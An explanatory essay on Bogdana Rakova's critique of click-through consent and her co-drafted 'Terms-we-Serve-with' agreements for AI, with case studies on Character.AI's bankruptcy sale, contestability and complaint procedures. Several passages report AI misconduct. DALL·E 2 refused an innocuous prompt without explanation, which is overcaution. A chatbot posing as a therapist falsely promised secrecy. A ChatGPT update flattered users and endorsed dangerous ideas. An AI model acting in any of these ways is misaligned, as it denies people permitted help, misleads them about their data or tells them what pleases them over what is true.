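# Bogdana Rakova on consent, contestability and user agreements for AI

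## What a click on "I agree" does and does not establish

Bogdana (Bobi) Rakova is a computer scientist who studies the contracts between AI companies and the people who use their products. She is an affiliate of the research institute Data & Society. According to its profile, *Bogdana Rakova*, she led audits of algorithms at the consultancy Accenture, was a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation from 2022 to 2024, and then joined the law firm DLA Piper, where she works on testing and safeguards for AI systems. During the fellowship, she argued that clicking to accept a company's terms of service is not meaningful consent. Terms of service are a contract a company sets for all its users, usually with no room to negotiate. With the legal scholar Megan Ma and the sociologist Renee Shelby, she proposed a replacement called Terms-we-Serve-with, which companies would write together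 with the people affected.

Rakova's argument began with her attempt to use DALL·E 2, OpenAI's system for making images from written descriptions. She described the attempt in April 2022. Few people had access, so she took up a friend's offer to run prompts for others. One of her prompts asked for the system's feelings about environmental degradation. The response was a notice that the request might not follow OpenAI's content policy, with a suggestion to try another prompt, but without specifying which rule was at issue. Rakova read the policy, which listed eleven forbidden categories, and could only guess at the reason. The prompt might have counted as political, as deception because of climate disinformation, or as harassment because of the word "degradation". She could appeal only by writing to a general support address, which she likened to a black hole.

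She acknowledged that nothing was at stake, and this is one person's evening with a research project. But the policy was short and she had read it, so the usual complaint that user agreements are too long to read did not apply. She still could not tell what she had done wrong or who would decide. She then made the broader claim that agreeing to terms of service is "perhaps the most falsely given form of consent".

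### The contract behind the click

A contract needs mutual assent, which means both parties agree to the same terms. Lawyers sometimes call this a "meeting of the minds", but courts look at what people did, not what they were thinking, so a signature binds a person who never read the contract. A contract also needs consideration, which is what each side gives in return for what it gets, such as money for goods in a sale. A contract of adhesion is one in which one party writes all the terms and the other can only accept or reject them. Such contracts are generally valid, although a court can refuse to enforce a term it finds grossly unfair.

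*Terms-we-Serve-with* (2023), by Rakova, Shelby and Ma, takes its history of digital assent from Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. Boxed software came with a shrinkwrap licence, which the buyer accepted by tearing open the plastic. On the web this became clickwrap, which the user accepts by clicking a button. In some cases clickwrap gave way to browserwrap (most lawyers write "browsewrap"), where the terms treat visiting a site as acceptance, so a person cannot look at them without supposedly agreeing. Rakova and her co-authors call the torn plastic and the click proxies of consent, because they draw legal attention to the act and away from what the person agreed to. Lemley writes, in an abstract that Public Citizen reproduced, that contract law "has lost its way" and become a means for large businesses to impose conditions on others.

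### Five complaints and the evidence for them

Rakova's case contains several complaints that are easy to run together. They rest on evidence of very different strength.

The most familiar doubt about a click on "I agree" is that people do not read the terms. Rakova's *Engaging on Responsible AI terms* (2023) cites Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor for the claim that reading a year's worth of privacy policies would take nearly 76 working days, but that number is not in their study. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor measured the policies of the 75 most popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. From audience data, they estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading all those sites' policies would take 244 hours, or about 30 eight-hour working days,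 within a range of 181 to 304 hours. New Hampshire Public Radio reported the result correctly in 2012. The 76 days come from the journalist Alexis Madrigal's account of the study in The Atlantic, which Time repeated in *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies*. That is 608 hours, twice the top of the researchers' range. Madrigal also repeats the study's national total of 53.8 billion hours, which works out to roughly 244 hours for each of the 221 million Americans then online.

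Even the corrected figure of six weeks of full-time reading is no more realistic than fifteen. The study is a thought experiment, though, based on browsing habits from 2008 and on privacy policies alone, and it estimates how long reading them would take, not how many people do it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and another 22% said they sometimes do.

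Kang and McCosker (2026), in *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, cite that survey and add measurements of 13 platforms' terms, collected in 2025. Most of the terms would take an adult 15 to 30 minutes to read silently, and most readability formulas put them at senior secondary or university level. The researchers also counted vague expressions from a list of 30, such as "may" and "third parties", which made up between 2.9% of the words (Pinterest) and 7.2% (LinkedIn). This count is rough, because a program did it with no human check and "may" is often an ordinary way to grant a permission. The study also did not test whether anyone understood the documents. It shows that they are hard to read but that a determined reader could get through any one of them, so the problem is how many there are.

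Even users who read the terms could seldom change them. In *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*, Fortnow and Kim examined OpenAI's terms as of August 2023. The company offered its services "as is", without warranties, and capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Disputes had to go to arbitration, with no class actions, unless the user filled in a form within thirty days. The form gave users a real and simple choice, but only if they had read far enough to learn of it.

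Rakova and her co-authors add that users cannot know what they are giving up. The benefit of a service is clear when a person signs up, but the drawbacks may depend on how a model fails or what the company later does with the data. They conclude that the user gives no "reliable consideration". This is doubtful as legal doctrine, since courts rarely ask whether an exchange was wise or fully understood, only whether there was one. The argument is much stronger as a description of the user's position, especially with AI products, because even their developers cannot list every way the products might cause harm.

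The best-documented complaint is that companies change the terms on their own. For *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky*, Ireland and Beelen worked with the legal scholar Tim Samples to collect 861 versions of the terms of 50 prominent platforms, from 1999 to 2025. The terms changed 1.42 times a year on average, and many revisions were extensive. Over the same period, their average length grew from about 2,086 words to 10,562, while the difficulty of the language stayed roughly constant. Earlier research had found that negotiated contracts such as government bonds hardly change, and Ireland and Beelen suggest that online terms change more because one side can easily rewrite them. The averages don't show whether a given change helped or hurt users. But because terms change so often, a click in 2020 is weak evidence of assent to the text in force five years later. OpenAI's 2023 terms dealt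 with this by treating continued use as agreement to a revised version.

Rakova uses the example of Zoom, the video-calling company. In August 2023, customers discovered that terms revised earlier that year appeared to let Zoom train AI models on their content. She cites the backlash as a lesson in companies' power to alter terms inconspicuously, and the example supports her point, since the wording had attracted little notice until then. But the backlash also led Zoom to back down within days and rule out training on customers' audio, video and chats, a protection customers had not gained by individually agreeing to the terms.

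Some people are never asked to agree to the terms. When a university requires exam-proctoring software, the contract that matters is between the university and the vendor. A student may fully understand the risks and still have no say, short of giving up the exam. Rakova and her co-authors offer this as an example and give no figures for how common it is. It is still the hardest of the five complaints to address within contract law, because shorter or clearer terms would not help someone who isn't asked to accept them.

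### The sale of Character.AI

A recent bankruptcy shows how an unread clause can affect users. Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, and many users confided in them. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. State attorneys general say more than 21 million American accounts have chat histories, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Colorado's attorney general said that families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off".

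*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) quotes the August 2025 privacy policy, under which the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger or a sale of assets. Character.AI revised the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was already looking for a buyer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "opaque" and asked how the company had told users about the changes. Whether the July revision changed the clause on mergers and sales is unclear.

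The clause mattered because American bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal information if the privacy policy in force on the day of filing forbids its transfer to outsiders. Hardly any user will have read the clause, but Character.AI's lawyers argued that because it permitted the transfer, the court did not need to appoint an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy. The judge did not require one, though he encouraged the company to consider it.

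Meanwhile, the product had been giving a different impression. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep whatever the user shared "just between you and me".

The outcome is milder than the early headlines suggested. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, the company named a buyer for the platform at more than $32 million. It said that it was not selling to a data broker, that the service would keep running, that users would keep their chat histories, and that the deal would exclude under-18s' accounts and data. The sale still needed the court's approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The states had asked for nine conditions on any buyer's handling of user data. Rijo (2026),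 in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the template sale contract of early November contained none of them. A careful reader of the policy could have foreseen that some data might one day pass to a buyer, but would have been much less likely to foresee a bankruptcy auction of conversations with a chatbot playing a therapist.

### How far courts accept a click

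Rakova's account of browserwrap can give the impression that courts will enforce any terms a company posts. Lemley came close to saying so in an earlier article, *Terms of Use* (2006). He found that every court that had considered a clickwrap licence had enforced it, and that most courts over the previous ten years had enforced shrinkwrap licences.

Browserwrap has done worse when companies have tried to use it against consumers. In Specht v. Netscape (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold people to a licence they could have found only by scrolling past the download button. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), another appeals court held that a link to the terms on every page of a shop's website, even close to the buttons a customer had to press, was not enough if nothing else prompted the customer to notice it. American courts generally look for actual knowledge of the terms, or for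 a reasonably conspicuous notice together with some act that signals agreement. Companies that use browserwrap claim that a visit alone binds the visitor, but this is not settled law.

For most AI products this makes little practical difference. Someone opening a chatbot account usually does click to accept, next to a visible link to the terms, and courts enforce that kind of agreement most readily. The click then establishes that the person had notice of some terms and signalled acceptance. It is not evidence that the person knew what the terms said or had any alternative.

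### The defence of standard terms

Whether that is a scandal depends on what one thinks a contract is for. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin contrasts two models. In the first, a contract rests on consent, which requires that a person understand the terms, have alternatives and probably be able to bargain. Hardly any click on "I agree" meets these conditions. The second model, which economists typically assume, treats the terms as part of the product, like a car's gearbox. Buyers do reasonably well without consenting to the gearbox's design.

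On the product view, standard terms have clear advantages. A company with a hundred million users cannot bargain with each of them, and using one form for everybody keeps the service cheap or free. It is also sensible not to read the terms. McDonald and Cranor valued the time needed to read every policy at $3,534 a year per person, which is a lot to spend learning about clauses one cannot change and disputes that will probably never arise. Consumer law removes the worst terms, and companies that want to keep their customers have reason to behave better than their contracts require, which is consistent with Zoom's retreat.

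Each of these protections has a weakness. Sellers compete on terms only if enough buyers notice them, and where too few do, harsh terms may be profitable. Reputation restrains a company less once it is bankrupt and selling its assets. Fortnow and Kim point out that much of commercial law consists of default rules that a contract can override, so a company may use its contract to remove the legal protection the defence relies on. They call this the "contracts trap".

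Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts most of Rakova's diagnosis but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Rakova and colleagues cite his 2009 article on the point that people pay little attention to terms. In that article, he also argues that the opportunity to read is a myth, because people will not use it however generously a company provides it, and that consumers would gain more from simple aids such as third-party ratings. Lemley would instead limit what the terms can do. According to Public Citizen's *Mark Lemley paper proposes presumption*, he proposes a presumption that a standard form cannot displace the default rules of contract law. Fortnow and Kim want a similar bar for AI products until there is industry-specific regulation. None of these remedies requires the user to do anything when signing up.

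Rakova and her co-authors want to make assent real, which requires more of users, or at least of some of them. They would not leave the matter to legislators because a statute has to cover every service at once and has tended to concentrate on personal data, whereas a user agreement can address the particular ways one system, in one setting, may hurt the people who depend on it. That is a fair point about what agreements could contain, but it does not answer Ben-Shahar's objection that ordinary users will not put in the time.

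## Drafting a user agreement with the people it affects

Terms-we-Serve-with avoids part of Ben-Shahar's objection, because most of the effort falls on a small group of affected people who help write the agreement before anyone else signs up. Rakova and colleagues set out the framework's five dimensions in the journal Big Data & Society in 2023. Co-constitution means writing the agreement with the people it affects. Addressing friction means looking in advance for conflicts and system failures. Refusal lets people knowingly decline all or part of the agreement. Complaint gives them a way to report harm, and disclosure-centred mediation commits the company to admitting harm and making amends. Co-constitution, friction and refusal shape the drafting, while complaint and mediation matter mainly once the system is in use.

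### Repair as the aim

The framework's aim comes from *Algorithmic reparation* (2021), by Davis, Williams and Yang. They criticise fair machine learning, a field that uses mathematical tests to make algorithms fairer. For a model that scores loan applicants, the tests include whether it ignores race, whether its error rates are equal across racial groups, and whether a given score means the same risk of default in each group. Davis and colleagues argue that such corrections always fall short because they do not address the inequalities that the models reproduce. Reparation means naming the harm and undoing it. Rakova applies the term to allocative harm, such as losing a loan or a job, and to representational harm, such as a demeaning stereotype. In *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), Davis and Williams propose redress as the basis for the ethics of algorithms in general.

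In the 2023 article, a reparative user agreement has mechanisms that allow and encourage the repair of algorithmic harm. This is a looser idea than the word "reparation" suggests, and the article does not settle who owes repair for which past wrongs. The meaning of reparations is itself philosophically contested, as Zhang (2023) points out in *Redress and worldmaking*. For someone drafting a contract, the aim is to begin with people who are already at a disadvantage and to agree on the remedy before anyone needs it.

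### Choosing and paying the co-drafters

Who should help write the agreement depends on what the system does. A lending tool and a health app affect different people, so the company has to consult experts in the field and find out who holds power in it. It should then prioritize groups that already face systemic inequality. Rakova and her co-authors say developers have tended to leave out disabled people, people in the Global South, and transgender and non-binary people. They also warn against assuming that everyone in such a group has the same experience. The company pays the co-drafters for their work.

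The co-drafters decide what the system is for and what should happen when it fails or hurts someone. They need not reopen every clause. According to the article, there should be explicit engagement on terms that materially affect the parties or carry risks nobody has yet defined. These would include liability and the use of personal data, but probably not routine details such as the company's postal address.

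An earlier version of the framework, published by the Mozilla Foundation, lists questions for a company to answer before it decides to build, deploy or buy a system. Some are about who takes part in designing and deploying the system, what they contribute and how the company rewards them. Another is about who is missing, including people who will never use the system but will live with decisions made with its help. This question is the most useful, because it brings in people like the student whose university has already signed with the proctoring company.

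Neither version has a rule for choosing between rival representatives or settling disputes among the co-drafters, and neither obliges the company to adopt what they write. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) helps clarify some of this. It describes a toolkit for companies subject to the European Union's AI law, and it too suggests drafting user agreements with affected people and paying outsiders for their time. The toolkit distinguishes consultation, which resembles ordinary user research, from inclusion, where outsiders influence the product, and collaboration, where they help set its purpose over a long partnership. Co-drafting in Rakova's sense requires at least inclusion. The toolkit also has companies ask whether participants could withdraw without harm to themselves or their communities.

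### Looking for conflict, and slowing people down

Rakova and colleagues use "friction" for two things that drafters should look for. One is conflict between people with different interests. For example, a clinic may want an AI note-taker to save time, while its patients want to know where the recording goes. The other is what happens when a system fails for real users, including people it wasn't intended for. The company's questions are therefore what tensions exist between the builders, policymakers and vulnerable groups, how the system fails, and whether different people experience the same failure differently.

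Much of the answer has to come from people outside the company. Users develop their own theories of how an algorithm treats them, and the article argues that researchers have paid too little attention to users' disagreements with it. It also draws on disability activism, in which people protest against an inaccessible design or work around it, exposing what its designers overlooked. The article calls for these conversations to continue after launch, since some failures will appear only then.

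Drafters can also add friction on purpose. In a 2022 essay for the Mozilla Foundation, Rakova borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking. She argued that technology companies try to remove every delay, but that some delays would help people reflect. Her examples were a Twitter prompt to read an article before sharing it, Apple's weekly screen time report, and a Mozilla browser extension for reporting harmful YouTube recommendations. Only the Twitter prompt interrupts people who are about to act, and the essay gives no evidence on whether any of the three changed what people did. Rakova usefully points out that terms of service and cookie notices are already friction. They stop people and ask them to agree to something they have no time to understand, so an interruption alone isn't enough to make people think.

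Rakova later developed the idea in a project called Speculative Friction. The Mozilla Foundation's launch announcement described a library of helpful frictions and of design fictions, which are imagined products or documents that people use to debate a possible future. A user agreement can be a design fiction when people draft terms for a system that does not exist yet to work out how it might hurt them. The announcement also cited proposals from policy experts, including a time delay on social media and questions that test whether a person understands the important consequences of an action. Character.AI's users would have learned more from one such question, about what a sale of the company would mean for their chats, than they did from the privacy policy.

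In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, one of Speculative Friction's own interviews, Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, warns against adding too much friction. He argues that it has to serve a purpose, such as giving people time to consider the consequences or think of an alternative. Towns put speed bumps on some residential streets but use other measures on highways, and nobody wants a bump every five yards. He sees a use for friction in medicine, for example, where a clinician might otherwise accept an AI tool's output without applying their own expertise. For him, the hard part is deciding how, when and in what form to add it. His principle is sensible, but it doesn't give drafters a way to calculate whether a particular delay is worth the annoyance, so they would have to test it on users.

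### Writing in refusal

The idea of informed refusal comes from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. While informed consent gives people information so that they can grant permission, informed refusal requires the company to plan for the real possibility that they will say no. Rakova and colleagues want the agreement to explain how people can refuse, let them do so even after signing up, and pair refusal with a search for a fair alternative. The right is worth little without an alternative, since a student who declines the proctoring software still needs another way to sit the exam.

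The article suggests bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults, and community-led audits as ways for groups to refuse. These are good ways for a group to collect evidence against a system, but they do not let it refuse anything. For that, the agreement would need a term that, for example, requires the company to suspend a feature if enough of the affected people reject it. The article does not propose such a term. The earlier version called this dimension "veto power", although its questions also covered feedback and who should receive it.

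### What the sample clauses would require

In October 2023, Rakova published draft wording for some of these ideas in *Engaging on Responsible AI terms*, a post for Stanford's centre for legal informatics. She advises companies to explain, in both the agreement and the product, where they use AI, how it may fail, what risks follow, and whether they use people's data to build or improve models. She doesn't draft a clause for this disclosure, but she adds prompts from Jordan Famularo's reporting template, under which a company would state how it collects each type of user information, who receives that information, how long the company keeps it, and what it does about bias in its algorithms.

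A company that followed this advice would have to commit to specifics, which most platforms' vague terms avoid. Its agreement would also be longer, and length is already one reason people do not read such documents. To address this, Rakova suggests replacing some of the reading with a quiz, a game or realistic scenarios, but she reports no trial of any of them.

Her negotiation clause gives users the option of "using a third party tool to negotiate the terms" of their agreement, including those on liability and disputes. The company would have to receive proposals made through such a tool and keep the negotiation open as circumstances change. The clause does not specify the tool or who pays for it. More seriously, it does not set a deadline for a reply, specify which terms apply in the meantime, or require the company to agree to anything, so a company could reject every proposal and still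 comply.

The opt-out clause covers users who do not want to negotiate, or who want to refuse a specific term, and promises to "allow for your voice to intervene on the reasons why". Read literally, this obliges the company to hear an explanation, but not to release the user from the refused term or guarantee that they can keep using the service. The company would also have to provide a forum for repairing harm, though the draft leaves the forum's name blank. The firmest promise, at the end, is that the company must ask for explicit consent before it uses information from the forum in bug bounties or audits.

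Rakova presents the clauses as starting points, so it would be unfair to judge them as finished contracts. But they leave out the parts that would limit the company's power. For example, a usable opt-out clause would need to list the terms a person can refuse and state that refusing them does not end the service.

### What Eigen's experiment measured

To support co-drafting, Rakova and colleagues cite experiments by the legal scholar Zev Eigen, who they say offered people the choice to change even a single term. *When and Why Individuals Obey Contracts* (Eigen 2012) reports the main result, that people comply more with contracts they had some part in negotiating. The design and numbers are in his doctoral thesis, *The Behavioral Theory of Contract* (Eigen 2009).

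Eigen recruited 1,860 people through online advertisements that promised a free DVD for completing a survey about work. The survey was deliberately tedious: 480 questions, one to a page, with a four-second wait between pages and no hint of how many remained. He assigned people at random to four groups:

- The first group accepted ordinary boilerplate, with a promise to finish the survey in its fifth paragraph.
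- The second made a trivial choice about how the researchers could contact them, and then accepted the same contract.
- The third chose between promising to finish the survey and giving up their choice of DVD.
- The fourth signed nothing.

| Group | Average number of questions answered before first trying to quit |
|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 82.4 |
| Trivial choice | 91.9 |
| Choice of the term that mattered | 106.8 |
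| No contract | 78.1 |

People who had chosen the important term answered about 30% more questions than those given boilerplate, a statistically significant difference. The trivial choice made no significant difference, and neither did boilerplate compared with no contract. Only 47 people finished the survey without trying to quit.

The 30% may overstate the effect of choosing the term. Eigen dropped the 26 people who chose to give up their choice of DVD, which removed some of those least willing to finish. The comparison also includes only 266 of the 454 people assigned to the group given a choice, against 381 of the 484 given boilerplate, so the groups may no longer have been alike. Eigen also suggests that knowing about the term may matter more than choosing it. People in the boilerplate group who spent at least 15 seconds scrolling through the contract kept going about as long as those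 who had chosen the term, although people who scroll through contracts may be more patient.

The larger difficulty for Rakova's argument is that Eigen measured compliance, by how long signers put up with a burdensome promise. The researchers wrote both options, and the result does not show that participation makes terms fairer or that people would draft better ones. A company could use the finding to get more out of its users by offering them a choice between two terms that both suit the company.

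The article that Rakova and her co-authors cite is a companion paper on reading, *Experimental Evidence of the Relationship between Reading the Fine Print and Performance* (Eigen, 2012). Eigen found that people spent almost three times as long reviewing a contract when they had less information outside it. This complicates the advice on disclosure, because a prominent notice about one term may draw attention away from the rest.

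### Representation, cost and motive

Rakova and her co-authors concede that companies can invite participation just for show, which they call "participation-washing". They add that the usual forums may be inaccessible to the people who most need a say, and that taking part can be dangerous for some, such as undocumented migrants. Paying participants helps with the unfairness of unpaid work, but a company can still pay people and ignore them. Under the framework, companies record the changes resulting from participation in the user agreement. A public list of the proposals they turned down would be a better test of whether they took participants seriously.

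Even sincere co-drafting doesn't settle who can speak for millions of users. Facebook tried the opposite approach in April 2009, after a protest over changes to its terms. According to Eigen, it invited comments on new governing documents and then gave all its users, about 175 million people, a week to vote for the old version or the revised one. Everyone could vote, but only between two texts that Facebook had written. Co-drafting gives the few people who take part far more influence than that, but gives everyone else none. A trade union's negotiators have a similar role, but union members can vote them out, and the framework has no equivalent.

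This also limits what co-drafting can do for mutual assent. The article says co-drafting turns the fiction of assent into reality. That may be true for twenty people who draft an agreement together, but later users still get a finished form to accept or refuse. The form may well be fairer, which is worth having, but it is still a contract of adhesion. Co-drafting fits best where the affected group is small and easy to identify, as with Kwanele, a South African startup for people reporting gender-based violence, which held a workshop with the authors.

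Time and expense are stronger objections to individual negotiation than to co-drafting. The Technology Liberation Front (2009), a blog opposed to technology regulation, argued that haggling over each term would turn every purchase into endless research, and that consumers do no better when they bargain with used-car salesmen. The post calls itself a half-baked theory, but its point about time is sound and counts against Rakova's negotiation clause unless software does most of the negotiating. Co-drafting happens once for each product or major revision, so a large company could spread the expense over all its users, but a small startup could not, and startups are among the framework's main intended users.

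Rakova reports in the Mozilla Foundation post that people who build AI often ask first why a company would agree to any of this. She replies that unequal power is itself the problem and that companies could use the framework to prepare for coming regulation. In the European Union, regulation creates little pressure so far because, as Hollanek and colleagues note, the AI Act leaves the involvement of outside stakeholders voluntary. Rakova also expects co-drafting to build trust, and Eigen's result suggests that it could improve compliance, but neither benefit gives a company much reason to give up a cap on liability. Even an organisation sympathetic to the cause may keep the usual protections. The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Service* (2025), written after Rakova's fellowship there ended, require people who share data on its platform to accept individual arbitration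 and waive class actions.

### The Terraso terms

The nonprofit Tech Matters, which makes open-source tools called Terraso to help communities and farmers manage land, voluntarily rewrote its terms of service, though not with Rakova's framework. Tech Matters' *What’s Dogfood Got to Do with It?* describes how its staff spent five months on the new terms with lawyers from a Silicon Valley firm, who worked for free. They wanted the terms to be easy to understand, legally enforceable and consistent with the organisation's own draft principles for the ethical use of data. They simplified the wording of each important provision and gave it a plain heading, rather than adapting a standard template.

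Some of the headings are unusually frank. "Content Removal is Unlikely to be Complete" introduces a warning that deleting every trace of a user's data may be impossible, and "The Services May Not Last Forever" introduces the arrangements for a shutdown. These are close to what Rakova means by disclosing how a system may fail. The heading "Your Feedback is a Gift" makes its term easier to understand, but the term still protects Tech Matters' ability to use people's suggestions.

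Tech Matters says its staff and the lawyers drafted the terms. It invited users to comment once the terms were finished, but does not mention any users helping to write them or having a right to refuse individual terms. The rewrite shows that a willing organisation can produce clearer terms without giving users a share in drafting them. The work took five months, even with free legal help and no co-drafters to recruit or pay.

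## Reporting harm, contesting decisions and making amends

The framework also provides for complaint and mediation, because even a carefully drafted agreement will not prevent every failure. Rakova discusses much of this as contestability, which researchers usually define as people's ability to challenge a machine's predictions. In her Stanford post, she extends the term to the data a system relies on and to every other stage of its life cycle. A loan applicant could then object to the records used to train a scoring model as well as to the score.

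This definition covers objections that an ordinary appeal would miss. But Rakova's examples of contestability mechanisms include customer feedback forms and thumbs-down buttons, which only give the company information that it is free to ignore. An appeal requires someone to reconsider a particular decision, and a remedy changes the complainant's situation, for instance by restoring an account or paying for a loss. A company can collect a lot of feedback without offering either. When DALL·E 2 rejected Rakova's prompt, she was left with a support address, which was little more than a way to send feedback.

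*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a stricter model by Lyons and colleagues, in which people must learn of a decision, learn that they can contest it, receive an explanation and have a way to trigger a review. A thumbs-down button meets none of these conditions. The article also covers the work of Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, legal scholars whom Rakova cites on the right to contest AI. They distinguish rights that only provide a procedure from rights that also specify the grounds for a challenge. They also distinguish rules, which fix details such as deadlines, from standards, which leave the details for later. Under their scheme, Rakova's draft terms provide a procedure but no grounds, and leave almost all the details for later.

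### One complaint, from report to repair

Rakova and colleagues describe parts of the procedure in their 2023 article and the Stanford post, which together suggest how it would work. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get a protection order, and it sends her to an office that closed last year. She reports the mistake through the product. Someone at the company confirms receiving the report, acknowledges the problem and follows up with her. The report also goes to an archive run by a trusted third party, and a forum outside the company verifies and reviews it. If she and the company still disagree, they choose an impartial mediator together. The company explains what happened, takes responsibility and apologises. It then corrects the chatbot and investigates why its information was out of date.

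The search for a reason comes from the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, who treats a complaint as evidence of a problem in the institution that began before anyone complained. On this view, correcting one address is not enough if nobody at the company is responsible for checking the others. The draft terms do not oblige the company to do either, and they set no deadlines, even though a woman who needs protection tonight needs the right address long before any mediation begins.

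Her complaint is unusually easy to make because she can see what went wrong, which people often can't. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each read a fictional letter from their city, which used an AI system to help find illegal holiday rentals. The Amsterdam version threatened a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave the owner six weeks to object by phone.

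All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers gave them a list of numerical weights, such as +3.87 for the street code, but this did not help because it did not show what they had supposedly done wrong. They generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation.

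The participants were property owners responding to an imaginary letter, and a third of them knew a lot about AI, so they may have been more confident than most people who face such decisions. Their answers support Rakova's plan for outside review and collective complaint. They also show that a complaint procedure needs to start earlier than hers does, by giving people a usable explanation of the decision.

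### Who appoints and pays the reviewer

Under Rakova's draft clause, users "should voice any perceived experiences of harms", and an "independent external accountability forum" would review their reports. The forum's name is also left blank, and the clause does not specify who appoints its members, who pays them or whether the company must act on their findings. The reviewers are not meaningfully independent if the company can choose and dismiss them, and a user whose complaint is upheld may still get no remedy if the forum can only make recommendations.

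In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), Dai, Raji and colleagues compare the options for who should collect public reports about an AI system. The company that runs the system has the most information and can fix it directly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them private. An outside body can bring press or legal pressure, but it knows little beyond what people report and often depends on grants. They give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, which no longer exists.

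Companies can pay for review without having full control over it. Meta uses a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on its platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by having national regulators certify independent bodies to settle content moderation disputes, with online platforms paying most of the fees. These bodies cannot impose a binding settlement, but users keep the right to go to court. If Rakova's clause worked this way, it would answer the questions of who appoints the reviewers and who pays them, although a small startup might struggle with the fees.

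The reviewer also needs to look at complaints together. Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes individual complaints to financial companies, which must respond. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the bureau's database as a whole, although the bureau says complaints inform its enforcement work. The vaccine reporting system VAERS was designed to find patterns. Officials check whether reports of a side effect are more frequent than expected. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the heart inflammation associated with COVID-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men.

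An apology to one user may end that person's dispute while the same fault continues to affect others, so Rakova's scheme needs this second kind of work. Machine-readable reports would make it easier. But complaints are a poor measure of how common a fault is, because some groups report more than others and some people file false reports. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this, and their work is a proposal rather than a trial. Their best example is an informal one from April 2025, when users complained on social media that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. The complaints spread partly because the examples were funny or alarming, and complaints about duller errors, such as a wrong address for a court office, would lack that advantage.

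### The clauses on disputes and liability

Under another of Rakova's draft clauses, any dispute between the user and the company "will be resolved through arbitration or mediation". A mediator helps the two sides reach a settlement, which either can refuse, while an arbitrator decides the case, usually with very little chance of appeal. The clause does not specify who chooses between the two processes or what happens if mediation fails.

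Rakova's arbitration clause probably also keeps users out of court, at least in the United States, where courts generally enforce arbitration agreements in consumer contracts. The clause does not ban class actions, but this may not help users much, since the Supreme Court held in Lamps Plus v. Varela (2019) that an ambiguous agreement does not permit class arbitration. It lacks even the opt-out in OpenAI's 2023 terms, which is surprising in a document meant to give users more power. The clause would serve that purpose better if it offered mediation first, at the company's expense, and stated that users can still sue.

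Her liability clause has the opposite problem, since it gives the company almost no protection. Companies usually exclude liability for indirect and consequential losses, such as income a person loses when a faulty system locks them out of their account. Rakova keeps the standard list of excluded damages but applies the exclusion only "to the extent that there is no demonstrable harm". The exclusion therefore stops applying once a person shows harm, and a person who cannot show harm would rarely recover such damages anyway.

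This would be a large concession, and few companies' lawyers would accept it. Users would still have to prove harm. Rakova says that liability clauses should address the social harms of algorithms, but she does not specify in her draft what counts as demonstrating one. A demeaning stereotype may leave no record, unlike a lost job offer, and the company holds most of the evidence about how its system behaved. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that a contested decision was fair. A similar rule here would help users more than the broad wording does.

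### The Kwanele workshop

The 2023 article's one practical case is Kwanele, which was building a chatbot to explain the law, guide people through reporting violence and offer emotional support. Rakova and colleagues recruited 15 experts in AI transparency and accountability through a Mozilla working group, including Kwanele staff, academics, policymakers and people from civil society. They met online and split into five groups, one for each dimension of the framework. Each group spent an hour discussing set questions and imagined situations while a moderator kept a record. The researchers then carried out a thematic analysis, which means they looked for recurring ideas in the records and grouped them. They arrived at five recommendations:

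- User agreements should communicate better and use realistic scenarios instead of a single yes-or-no choice.
- People need clear ways to escalate a report of harm, suited to different communities.
- Staff should confirm, recognise and acknowledge each complaint, and follow up with the person affected.
- The interface should be compassionate and transparent, and encourage users to look after themselves.
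- Product teams should hear regularly from the frontline workers who handle reports.

The last of these responds to participants' remarks, reported in the Mozilla Foundation's account, that product teams often have no proper channel to the staff who deal with users. The recommendations are sensible, but such a small workshop of people already interested in AI accountability can only produce ideas. The article does not list survivors of violence among the groups of participants, and it reports no measured outcome, such as whether people found it easier to complain or whether any complaint led to a repair. It says that Kwanele had taken steps towards putting the ideas into practice, but does not describe those steps.

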